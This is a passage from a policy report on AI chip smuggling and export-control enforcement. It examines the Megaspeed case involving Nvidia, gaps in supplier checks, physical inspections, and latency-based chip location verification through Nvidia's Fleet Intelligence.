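Known cases can't show how much smuggling there is in total because nobody knows what share of it investigators find. The true volume is twice what they have found if they catch half of it, and 20 times as much if they catch a twentieth. The known cases are probably not typical either, since a scheme is more likely to become public if it involves many people, uses careless paperwork or gives someone a reason to report it to the police. Prosecutions could rise because smuggling has increased or only because there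 are more investigators.

Most investigations also take years to develop, according to a lawyer who defends companies in such cases (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Lui was arrested in October 2026 over shipments allegedly made in 2023 and 2024. The cases now in court therefore reveal little about smuggling in 2026, because rules, prices and chips have changed since 2024.

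Comparing independent lists of smuggled shipments would help estimate the total. Suppose prosecutors knew of 40 shipments and trade researchers had found 50, with four on both lists. The researchers would have found a tenth of the prosecutors' shipments, which suggests that their 50 are about a tenth of the total, which would be about 500. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. The method fails if some shipments are hard for everyone to find, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI chips.

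### Who found the diversions

The clearest example of a supplier catching would-be smugglers is an order from October 2023 that the supplier never filled. An American named Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California server maker, on behalf of a company in Thailand. Of these, 600 contained chips that could not be exported to China without a licence. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

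The following January, English asked the server maker to add two associates to emails about its compliance review. The server maker replied that one associate's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. In February the chip supplier, which Gerut's account indicates was Nvidia, tried to verify the end user in Thailand and couldn't. The sale fell through after English had paid more than $20 million.

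In this case both companies looked beyond the certificate while they could still refuse to deliver. But two months later English tried to order another 500 servers in the name of a different Thai company, and that deal failed too. Prosecutors charged English and two others in March 2026, more than two years after the server maker first asked questions.

The table below sets this case beside the others, including the Gigabyte rack in Shanghai.

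| Case | What is publicly known about its discovery | Did the chip supplier or server maker find it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders for Thailand | Server maker questioned the order, then the chip supplier could not verify the end user | Yes, before delivery |
| Singapore fraud case | Anonymous tip | Not as far as is known |
| Malaysian seizures | Customs inspection in October, no details for June | No |
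| C4ADS's 50 shipments | Researchers studied trade records | No |
| Gigabyte rack in Shanghai | Journalists obtained Chinese documents | No, Gigabyte traced the sale afterwards |
| Super Micro, US case | Nothing about the first lead | Unknown |
| B300 servers, Taiwan | Super Micro says its cooperation led to the arrests of two former employees | Unknown |
| Hsu | Nothing about the first lead | Unknown |
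| Lui | Nothing about the first lead | Unknown |
| Janford Realtor | Law enforcement stopped two shipments, nothing about the first lead | Unknown |

A supplier or server maker is known to have discovered the scheme in one of the ten cases. Outsiders discovered it in four, and it is unclear who did in the other five. The public record does not credit the chip supplier with the discovery in any of the nine cases where the chips had already left the seller.

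This count may be unfair to suppliers. Prosecutors often keep their first lead secret, and Nvidia told Gerut that its due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. The anonymous tip in Singapore could have come from someone at a server maker. Suppliers also refuse suspicious orders that never become court cases, and these refusals are harder to see than suppliers' failures to catch smuggling after a sale.

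Even so, a supplier's best chance to catch smuggling seems to come before delivery, when the buyer still needs the supplier's approval. The people who found smuggled chips after delivery had information that suppliers don't routinely receive, such as the contents of a box at an airport or a document from a Chinese lender.

A supplier could use the same checks before delivery to enforce a safety condition against resale, and could refuse any buyer whose end user it cannot verify. The cases provide almost no evidence about a condition on training, because investigators were trying to prove where the chips went and have published very little about what anyone in China did with them.

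## Megaspeed and the limits of a supplier's own checks

Megaspeed International, a neocloud registered in Singapore, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). US officials suspect that some of its chips went on to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and nobody had reported charges against it or Nvidia by November 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

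Most front companies in the smuggling cases only had to deceive a seller until delivery, but Megaspeed was Nvidia's official partner for years, and Nvidia's staff visited its sites several times. Its case is therefore the best public test of how much a supplier can learn about a large customer through its own checks.

### From gaming subsidiary to cloud partner

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore arm of the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reports that 7Road's owners include China's central government and several local governments. In March 2023 the Singapore company was renamed Megaspeed, and ownership passed to a firm controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, who became Megaspeed's managing director. She is not related to Jensen Huang.

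That November she sold Megaspeed to Swiftdata, a shell company only weeks old. *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (Cheong, 2026) reports that Swiftdata's owner, a Singaporean called Tan Yong Pong, became a director of Megaspeed on November 10, the day company filings show Huang Le leaving. A week later the US licence requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent took effect, so Megaspeed's access to chips then depended on whether it was really Singaporean. The timing may be a coincidence, and nothing public explains the sale.

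Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days after the change of ownership, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises an earlier Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg's 2026 report instead counts the four days from Megaspeed's "creation". Four days is very little time to vet a new owner, though Nvidia could have started its checks before the sale.

Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and no revenue. Its assets then grew from $33 million to $3 billion in a year, according to company filings cited in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026).

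Nvidia's compliance team concluded that Megaspeed's owner was "based and headquartered outside China", with no Chinese shareholders. That matches the company register. But a human resources manager in Singapore told The New York Times that most of the directors were based in China and most of the clients were Chinese. Reporters found two employees in the office. When they went to Swiftdata's address, they found an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach Tan Yong Pong.

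The register was also a poor guide to who ran the company. In a joint statement, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say Huang Le was chief executive in June 2025, 19 months after the filings show her leaving. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. A know-your-customer check that relied only on the official filings would have missed her.

### Purchases through Aivres

Megaspeed bought its chips through Speedmatrix, a subsidiary it set up in Malaysia in early 2024. Import records list more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion, to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025. One shipment, on June 27, 2024, contained $25.4 million worth of servers with Nvidia's H800 chips. The New York Times visited the importer's address on that record and found a run-down shopfront with a construction company's sign.

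Most of the chips came from Aivres, the Californian server maker that also sold the racks in Indonesia. WireScreen, which compiles business records, identifies Aivres as the American subsidiary of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker. The United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. Nvidia could not sell to Inspur without a licence, but legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres could buy freely because it was based in California.

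Nvidia was therefore relying on a server maker with a blacklisted parent to know where the chips went. In December 2026, about two and a half years after the June shipment, Nvidia said it was still finishing its checks on Aivres and had no plans to supply the company.

Another Chinese company had an interest in the machines. On June 18, 2024, nine days before that shipment, Speedmatrix pledged equipment to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Cheong and Liang (2026) report in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* that Apex could claim the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. A Chinese-owned company could thus have acquired the chips without buying them. Journalists found the pledge in corporate records, so Nvidia probably could have too.

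The short-seller Culper Research alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's purchases by sending billions of dollars through Apex. The allegation is unproven, but Megaspeed clearly needed a lot of outside money.

### The inspections of 2024 and 2025

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. That September, a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Johor and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, three people familiar with the inspection told The New York Times. Boxed chips worry inspectors because a company can show them to a visitor and then ship them elsewhere. But an honest company might also have boxed chips while it waits for power or cooling.

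The same three people said US officials then shared their concerns with Nvidia, Singapore and Malaysia. If so, Nvidia had a government warning before Megaspeed's biggest purchases. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which retells Bloomberg's investigation, reports that most of these came in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start.

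In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers jointly inspected the company and interviewed Huang Le. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Most of the chips had arrived by the time Nvidia acted, and neither department has explained why it acted when it did.

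Nvidia continued to defend Megaspeed in public. In October 2025 its spokesman said that staff had visited that week and "found no evidence of diversion", only "a small commercial cloud". He also confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, but didn't say why. Nvidia's public defense is compatible with its sales policy, because a supplier can find no proof of diversion and still decide that a customer is too risky. But anyone who heard only the public defense would have thought Nvidia was more confident than its sales policy suggests.

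### Counting the chips

In December 2025, Bloomberg tried to check whether Megaspeed still had what it had bought. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records showed that the company had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, containing 136,000 chips. That is about $34,000 per chip, a plausible price.

More than half of the chips were Blackwells, so Megaspeed should have had at least 68,000 of them. Nvidia's visitors saw only a few thousand Blackwells in Megaspeed's data centres, according to inventory details that US officials received. If "a few thousand" means 4,000, at least 64,000 were somewhere else. Epoch AI also reads Bloomberg's report as implying that the data centres were short tens of thousands of chips.

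An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that staff had checked separate warehouses too, and that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the number in storage matched the number outstanding. The sum itself is simple:

unexplained chips = chips delivered − chips installed − chips in storage − chips lawfully moved elsewhere

| Number of Blackwell chips | Who could supply it | What is public |
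| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivered | Megaspeed, Aivres and any other sellers | At least 68,000, from customs records |
| Installed in data centres | Megaspeed, and Nvidia from its visits | A few thousand |
| In storage | Megaspeed, and Nvidia if its staff counted them | No figure |
| Sold, returned or moved abroad | Megaspeed, and customs for declared exports | No figure |

The storage figure matters most. About 4,000 Blackwells would be unexplained if the warehouses held 60,000, and about 44,000 if they held 20,000. Nvidia's staff had been inside the warehouses and could have counted the chips, but Nvidia did not publish a figure, so outsiders have to take its conclusion on trust. It may have had good reasons not to publish one, such as a confidentiality agreement or the criminal investigation.

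A lack of electricity could explain a large stock of unused chips. A Blackwell chip needs roughly 1.8 kilowatts including its share of the server, so 68,000 would need more than 120 megawatts before cooling. Megaspeed was still arranging power when the chips arrived. In May 2025 it recorded an agreement for 96 megawatts at a Malaysian data centre, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). A company that had rushed to buy before a permit deadline might well have stored chips in a warehouse.

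The customs total could also be too high, because a chip that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia might appear in both countries' import records. Counting machines on different days could instead hide missing chips, because a machine counted in a warehouse on Monday could be counted again in a data centre on Friday. Matching serial numbers against the sellers' lists would avoid both errors, but Nvidia would need Aivres's help.

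In mid-December 2025 Nvidia said that it had identified "substantially" all the products sent to Megaspeed and would visit again, but it did not define "substantially". If 5% were still unaccounted for, that would be 6,800 chips, about half the Blackwells needed for the 90-day training run described earlier. A supplier that banned resale for safety reasons would have to decide in advance how many unaccounted-for chips it could accept.

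The list of data centres that Nvidia described to Washington also did not match Megaspeed's own account. In a 2024 presentation to investors, Megaspeed described a very large cluster of Nvidia chips "in a specific area" without naming the place. Investigators found a Chinese company with the same branding advertising jobs near a Shanghai site for work on restricted Nvidia chips. That site may have had nothing to do with Megaspeed's imports, and Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers at the time, according to Thairath Online. The Shanghai data centre where Bloomberg later found Gigabyte's rack also has links to Huang Le, but Gigabyte has not named its Malaysian customer.

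### The blacklisting of November 2026

The case drew far more attention in November 2026, after reports of a relationship between Huang Le and Jensen Huang. On November 12, Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to review its compliance and make a full inventory of its chips. It also said it had cooperated with BIS's inspections and took its obligations "extremely seriously".

Malaysia's trade ministry denied the next day that it had ever cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports that ministry officials had visited the data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but only as part of routine monitoring. Nvidia was looking for diversion when it visited, but like any visitor it could see only what was there on the day.

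BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies, including Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex, to the Entity List on November 23. American companies now need a licence to supply them and will probably not get one. BIS said the US government had determined that the seven companies were acting against the country's national security or foreign policy interests (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). A listing is an administrative decision and does not require a criminal conviction. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says it has never diverted chips in breach of US rules. Megaspeed maintains that it did "lawful business" (The Straits Times, *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

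*US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's online directory still listed Megaspeed as a cloud partner the day after the blacklisting. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. A landlord or lender who checked the directory during that time would have found Nvidia recommending a company it no longer sold to.

### What Megaspeed's internal records add

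On December 1, 2026, Reuters published details from 110 internal contract approvals that Megaspeed recorded in 2024 and 2025. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that they total about $13.3 billion (the figure in its title is in Singapore dollars). The total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals, so it does not measure sales and cannot be compared directly with the $4.6 billion of imports.

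Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained the necessary US licences. The documents do not show hardware reaching China.

Refundable deposits from Apex help explain where the money came from. In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded $2.12 billion in deposits for 615 systems, and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both were made under amendments to an agreement to supply computing power until March 2028. At about $3.45 million each, the systems are probably racks of 72 chips. If so, the 615 systems alone would contain about 44,000 chips, a large part of the Blackwells in the customs records.

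Some of Speedmatrix's purchases also match Apex's rentals closely:

| Speedmatrix's order from Aivres | Apex's agreement with Megaspeed | How they match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,248 servers with H200 chips, $547 million | 2,248 computing modules, $445 million | Same number of units |
| 249 modules with GB300 chips, $804 million | 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, $1.1 billion | 249 racks at 180 petaflops each make 44,820 |

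A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, and 180 petaflops is Nvidia's published 16-bit speed for a 72-chip GB300 rack. Reuters lists these purchases and rentals separately, so the match between them is an inference from the numbers. The match strongly suggests that Speedmatrix ordered particular machines to fill particular orders from Alibaba's subsidiary.

The legal question is whether Megaspeed was renting out its own chips or buying them on Alibaba's behalf. Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips abroad at the time, but US rules from 2023 restricted purchases made for them. Apex's deposits, its claim over the equipment and the matching orders make Megaspeed look like a purchasing agent. But Megaspeed leased the data-centre space itself, the agreements had a fixed term, and the deposits were refundable. Neoclouds also often sign a tenant before buying chips, because lenders want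 to know who will pay.

In this case, resale, rental and suspected smuggling could all involve the same machine. Nvidia would have a record of a sale to Aivres, an American server maker. Aivres would have a record of a sale to a Malaysian cloud company, and Megaspeed would have a record of a rental to a company in Singapore. None of these records would look unusual alone. If Megaspeed then sent some of the machines to China, as US officials suspect, the earlier records would still be genuine.

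A supplier that forbade rental to unnamed users might have had less trouble with Megaspeed. Renting to Alibaba was legal, so Megaspeed had little reason to hide Apex's name, and Nvidia knew enough about the business to call it permitted cloud activity. The supplier still would not have known which people at Alibaba used the chips, or whether Apex passed them on. The only information in the records that bears on a condition about large training runs is the size of each rental.

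Speedmatrix recorded the order for 249 GB300 modules in July 2025, the month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. At 72 chips per rack, that is about 18,000 chips, more than enough for the 90-day training run. Their combined computing power would be more than 80 times the threshold for requiring a licence under the November 2026 rule.

It is unclear whether Aivres delivered these racks. Cryptopolitan reports that another batch of Blackwells reached Megaspeed in November 2025, but does not say who sold them or when the seller bought the chips. It is also unclear whether Nvidia told its server makers to apply the "no sell" list. If it did not, Megaspeed could keep buying from them. If a supplier planned to punish a breach of a safety condition by withholding future chips, it would need every server maker to enforce the ban too.

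### Nvidia's account and its critics

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He said that Nvidia was still investigating, and that he believed it had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. These statements are about what he and Nvidia believed, so they could be true even if Megaspeed did divert chips.

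They also don't settle whether Nvidia had "knowledge" in the legal sense. Investigators would want to know what its compliance and sales staff had seen, as well as what Huang thought.

At the hearing, Huang told the committee's chairman, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The year before, he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. He now argues that "no company alone can stop smuggling" because it is too complex, and that industry and government have to work together.

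The Megaspeed case partly supports him. Nvidia couldn't compel Aivres or Megaspeed to let it inspect their records, and the Commerce Department was the first to report suspicious activity. Tom's Hardware similarly argues that export controls in general depend on intermediaries to enforce limits on use across borders and over long periods.

But a supplier could have found several warning signs without government powers. Megaspeed was a young company with little cash and a new owner who was hard to reach, and it was buying from a server maker with a blacklisted parent company. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, told The New York Times that Megaspeed's "many red flags" should have made Nvidia's executives question its access to the chips. "It's hard to see a justification for taking that risk," he said. Nvidia officials said Megaspeed had raised no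 red flags, and a person close to Nvidia's compliance division said Nvidia saw it as a new competitor for American cloud companies.

In an October 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called Megaspeed "yet another case of diversion", which went further than the evidence. He asked for an investigation, but Commerce had already opened one the year before. He also pointed out that Megaspeed's purchases came to nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales. Nvidia's phrase "a small commercial cloud" might describe what its visitors saw running, but it doesn't fit purchases that large.

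C4ADS found that Megaspeed has a web of owners who may have ties to China, but did not establish that they do. It recommends that suppliers verify end users after the sale and treat compliance as a continuing duty. At the December hearing, Senator Pete Ricketts questioned Huang's credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members.

Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. Huang also pointed to Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect smuggling. More staff could catch another customer with unexplained wealth, but only if they can overrule the people who want the sale.

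The Justice Department's investigation is still open. Cheong reports that Singapore's police found insufficient evidence of offences by Huang Le relating to Megaspeed, but that the government said on October 31 it was still investigating the company. PTI's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Li Ming, one of the men charged in Singapore's separate fraud case, took part in Megaspeed's major decisions.

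CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) describes Megaspeed's promised inventory as a "comprehensive census". The inventory could supply the missing storage figure, but Megaspeed is paying for it, so its value will depend on whether the lawyers publish serial numbers that Nvidia and Aivres can check. Even if every serial number matched, the inventory would show only where the chips are now, and Megaspeed has had some of them for more than two years.

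## Checking where chips are after delivery

A supplier can check where its chips are by sending someone to look or by testing the chips over the internet. Sending someone is one form of post-shipment verification, which uses visits or records checks to confirm that delivered goods are where they should be. The internet test, called location verification, estimates roughly where a chip is from how long it takes to respond to a message.

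### Visiting the data centre

The people who visit the invented neocloud in Johor might be BIS officers, the chip supplier's own staff or auditors from the server maker. BIS has legal powers that the others lack, but it has a small budget and outdated technology, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They suggest BIS could accredit private auditors to do some of the work, though no such scheme exists yet. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it would continue its own visits to customers.

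Before a careful inspection, the neocloud sends the inspectors its export licence, end-use statement, delivery logs, a plan of the racks and a list of the chips' serial numbers, and names the employees who will show them round. On the day, the inspectors choose a random sample of chips, find each one and compare its serial number with the list.

Whether inspectors notice missing chips depends on whose list they use. Suppose the neocloud bought ten racks of 72 chips, secretly sent three to Shanghai and declared the other seven. Inspectors working from its list would find all 504 chips and report no problems. To notice the missing 216, they would need the seller's list, which in this case the server maker holds. BIS has the quantities on licence applications and export filings, but these are running totals of shipments and don't show what should be on a site today. US rules do not generally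 require companies to keep inventory logs, but data centres that BIS has approved in advance must keep them and report twice a year.

Even a rough count of chips can help. If a company has bought 50,000 chips but its only building has space and power for 5,000, an inspector can tell that something is wrong without checking serial numbers.

A label is weak evidence that a machine is genuine, as the alleged replicas in the Super Micro case showed. Avellar and Grunewald add that, according to the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. They recommend checking the identity of everyone present, testing that the machines work and looking for signs that someone has moved a label. A stronger check is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using a secret key stored inside it, but this takes longer.

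Even a perfect inspection shows only what was present that day. If all 720 chips are in Johor on Tuesday, someone can still move them on Wednesday. Surprise visits make it harder to borrow machines to pass an inspection, but a supplier's staff need permission to enter a building, and asking for it gives advance warning.

Inspectors can also look in the wrong place. The International Atomic Energy Agency used to inspect mainly the nuclear sites that governments had declared, and it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. A neocloud could similarly keep one site in order and use another company to buy the chips it plans to divert.

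### Video calls and return requests

Avellar and Grunewald describe two ways to check chips without travelling, both of which they rate as less effective than a visit. In the first, an employee walks through the data centre with a camera while an auditor gives instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. The unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video. The second method uses fixed cameras, which can watch for longer and can be placed in view of one another so that they record tampering.

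The second method is to inspect chips chosen at random. Under the proposal, the owner of a selected chip would have 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would check it and send it back. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year, so data centres already have routines for removing them. A supplier could use its repair centres for the inspections instead.

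A return request would be more awkward for the newest machines, because four chips share one tray in a GB300 rack. A well-prepared smuggler might also meet the deadline for one chip, since a flight from Shanghai to Singapore takes less than six hours, but would be unlikely to meet it for fifty.

None of these methods follows a chip on its way to the customer. To do that, US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they suspected would go to China, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. They tracked only shipments under investigation, and a tracker in the packaging stops being useful once somebody unpacks the server.

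### How location verification works

A modern AI chip contains a secret key that is unique to it, and the supplier has a matching public key that can check the chip's signature but cannot forge it. Location verification uses these keys together with landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. A test would go roughly like this:

1. A landmark server in Singapore sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
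2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from this chip and that nobody prepared it earlier.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The last step works because no signal can travel faster than light. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance:

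maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A reply after 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 500 km of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai would take at least about 38 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore.

| Round trip from Singapore | Maximum distance | What the supplier learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ms | 100 km | The chip is in Singapore or a nearby part of Malaysia or Indonesia |
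| 5 ms | 500 km | It is somewhere in the region and cannot be in China |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | It still cannot be in any Chinese city |
| 45 ms | 4,500 km | It could be in Shanghai, or in Johor on a slow connection |

The method's main limit, shown in the last row, is that a slow reply doesn't prove a chip is far from the server, although a fast reply proves it is near. The test works like an alibi that ideally only an honest owner can provide. A supplier would therefore have to require a fast reply and investigate chips that fail to give one.

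Even a chip that is where its owner says it is will often reply more slowly than the formula allows, because cables rarely run in a straight line, messages wait in queues at busy points in the network, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took 10 milliseconds and the server did not allow for it, the maximum distance would be 1,000 km too large. These delays all enlarge the possible area, so they can cause a false alarm but can't make a distant chip look close. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes much of the delay from queues.

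*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that the accuracy of a location check depends mostly on how close the nearest server is to the chip. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the check is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is not accurate enough to tell two neighbouring data centres apart. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, expects the method to identify which country a chip is in.

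Even the country may be uncertain near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip that takes 2 milliseconds to reply to a server in Hanoi could still be in China. A second server helps, because the chip must be in the area where both circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a more flexible approach that uses past measurements from each server to estimate how likely the chip is to be in each area.

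### Trials and ways to cheat

Engineers have built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a trial on a rented cloud machine, which used existing internet measurement services instead of specially built landmark servers. The researchers tested whether the measured network delays were consistent with the machine's true location and with 11 false ones elsewhere in the world. The delays were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones.

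One of the 169 measuring points that responded appeared to reply in under a millisecond from a distant place, which is impossible. Its owner had registered the wrong location, and the researchers' method discarded the point because it disagreed with the others. This is encouraging for a system built from cheap public parts, but the false locations were only entries on a list, and a smuggler could do more than give a wrong address.

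A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could put it in an ordinary computer in Johor and answer location checks from there while the chip worked in Shanghai. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore recommends stronger physical protection for the key than today's chips have. Extracting keys from thousands of chips would presumably take much more work than moving thousands of labels.

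A fast private connection could also mislead a supplier that estimated distance from ordinary internet speeds. Ordinary traffic is slower than light in fibre, so a distant chip on an unusually direct line could look closer than it was. Assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre avoids most of this problem, but it enlarges the area where the chip could be. Radio signals travel faster still, at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious supplier would increase every distance by half.

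Someone who broke into a landmark server could change its measurements. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many servers near countries with a high risk of diversion and registering each chip at a particular site. These measures make cheating harder and may be enough to stop a small reseller, but a government with good engineers would be much more difficult to stop.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

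Fleet Intelligence is a free Nvidia service that monitors data-centre chips. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as optional software for keeping machines running well, and it became generally available in 2026. A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data to an online service that Nvidia runs, where the customer can view all its machines together.

The agent mostly reports data about the health of the machines, including power use, temperature, how busy each chip is, memory errors and faults in the connections between chips. It only reads data and can't change how a chip works. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can check what it collects. None of this data would show what a chip was computing.

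The service can also check a chip's identity. Each day, the agent collects measurements of the chip's internal software, which the chip signs with its own key, and Nvidia compares them with the expected values. Nvidia supports this check only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Owners of H100s and H200s can use the rest of the service, but without the same proof that a report came from a particular chip.

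It is less clear how the service establishes location. Customers can group their machines by "compute zone", but according to Nvidia's *Usage*, part of the agent's manual, the zone is an optional label that the operator types in and can later change. Reuters reported in 2025 that Nvidia had also built a way to estimate a chip's country from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. In its November 2026 announcement, Nvidia promised that customers can verify location for BIS audits, but did not explain whether the auditors would see a measured location or the operator's label. The difference is important because a smuggler could enter "Johor" as the label for chips in Shanghai.

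A customer's administrator can switch off Nvidia's service with one command to stop the agent and another to remove the machine from the service. The machine then sends Nvidia nothing, but the chip continues to work. When Nvidia announced the service, it said that its chips have no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors.

For audits, a customer can download an inventory signed by Nvidia. Nvidia's *Reports* documentation explains that the signature proves the service produced the file and nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't prove that the inventory is complete, because the customer can limit a report to certain zones or groups of machines, and a server that never joined the service can't appear in it. An auditor would still need the seller's list, as they would on a visit.

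Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips in November 2026. Nvidia hasn't published how many of its chips are in use, but at the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, its data-centre revenue in the October quarter represents about 2.7 million chips. The service therefore covered the equivalent of less than 4% of that quarter's sales. Megaspeed alone had imported 136,000 chips, according to the customs records that Bloomberg studied.

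### The requirement of November 2026

Coverage should grow, because Nvidia has begun requiring some customers to use the service. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, a Tom's Hardware article citing Bloomberg, reports that by early November cloud companies in the region had to register with the service to become official Nvidia partners. On November 30 Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States, whether or not they want partner status.

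Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to companies that refused. Nvidia also did not say whether BIS would see the data outside an audit. The requirement does not mention neoclouds in the United States, or universities and ordinary companies that run their own machines. A front company could avoid the requirement by claiming to be an ordinary company that runs its own machines, although that claim would look odd on an order for thousands of chips.

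In the same announcement, Nvidia created the post of chief compliance officer, which it had not yet filled. The officer will report to both the board and the chief executive. A new national security team, whose members have worked in government, will assess the risk of products, services and customers. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came three days before Huang testified in the Senate, so political pressure was probably a major reason for it.

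Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional base in Malaysia, told Martin that if using the service helped get customers approved, "by all means, we're going to do it". He also worried that the new US rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

His answer suggests how a supplier could introduce location checks for a safety condition. The supplier would not need a law or a new chip, because it could refuse to supply buyers who did not install the software. Nvidia has now announced that policy for a whole group of customers, but it has not yet shown that it will turn away a neocloud that doesn't comply.

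### Chips that never report

At present, a chip that never reports still runs normally, and its owner loses only the monitoring service. A smuggler has no reason to install the agent, so Fleet Intelligence can't find a diverted chip directly. It can only help a supplier work out which chips are missing, by crossing the chips that report off its list of chips sold.

Many chips will be silent for innocent reasons, such as still being in a box or in a new building waiting for electricity. Some owners keep their machines off the internet for security, and Fleet Intelligence has an offline mode for them that saves data to a file. Other chips will be broken, or someone will have stopped the agent and forgotten to restart it.

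A supplier that ignored silent chips because they were a small percentage of those sold could miss enough of them to train a frontier model. By the earlier estimate, Nvidia's customers other than hyperscalers bought roughly 1.2 million chips in the October quarter. If 2% of those were silent for innocent reasons, that would be 24,000 chips, more than the 14,000 Blackwells needed for the 90-day training run.

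A supplier would need a list of every chip it had sold and where each should be, a deadline for the first report, and somebody to follow up before it could learn anything from a chip's failure to report. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining the methods in this way, with constant automatic tests and a video call or visit when something looks wrong. If Megaspeed had been under such a system, Nvidia would have had a list of tens of thousands of Blackwells that had not reported, with their serial numbers and due dates. It would still have had to visit the warehouses to find out whether the chips were there.

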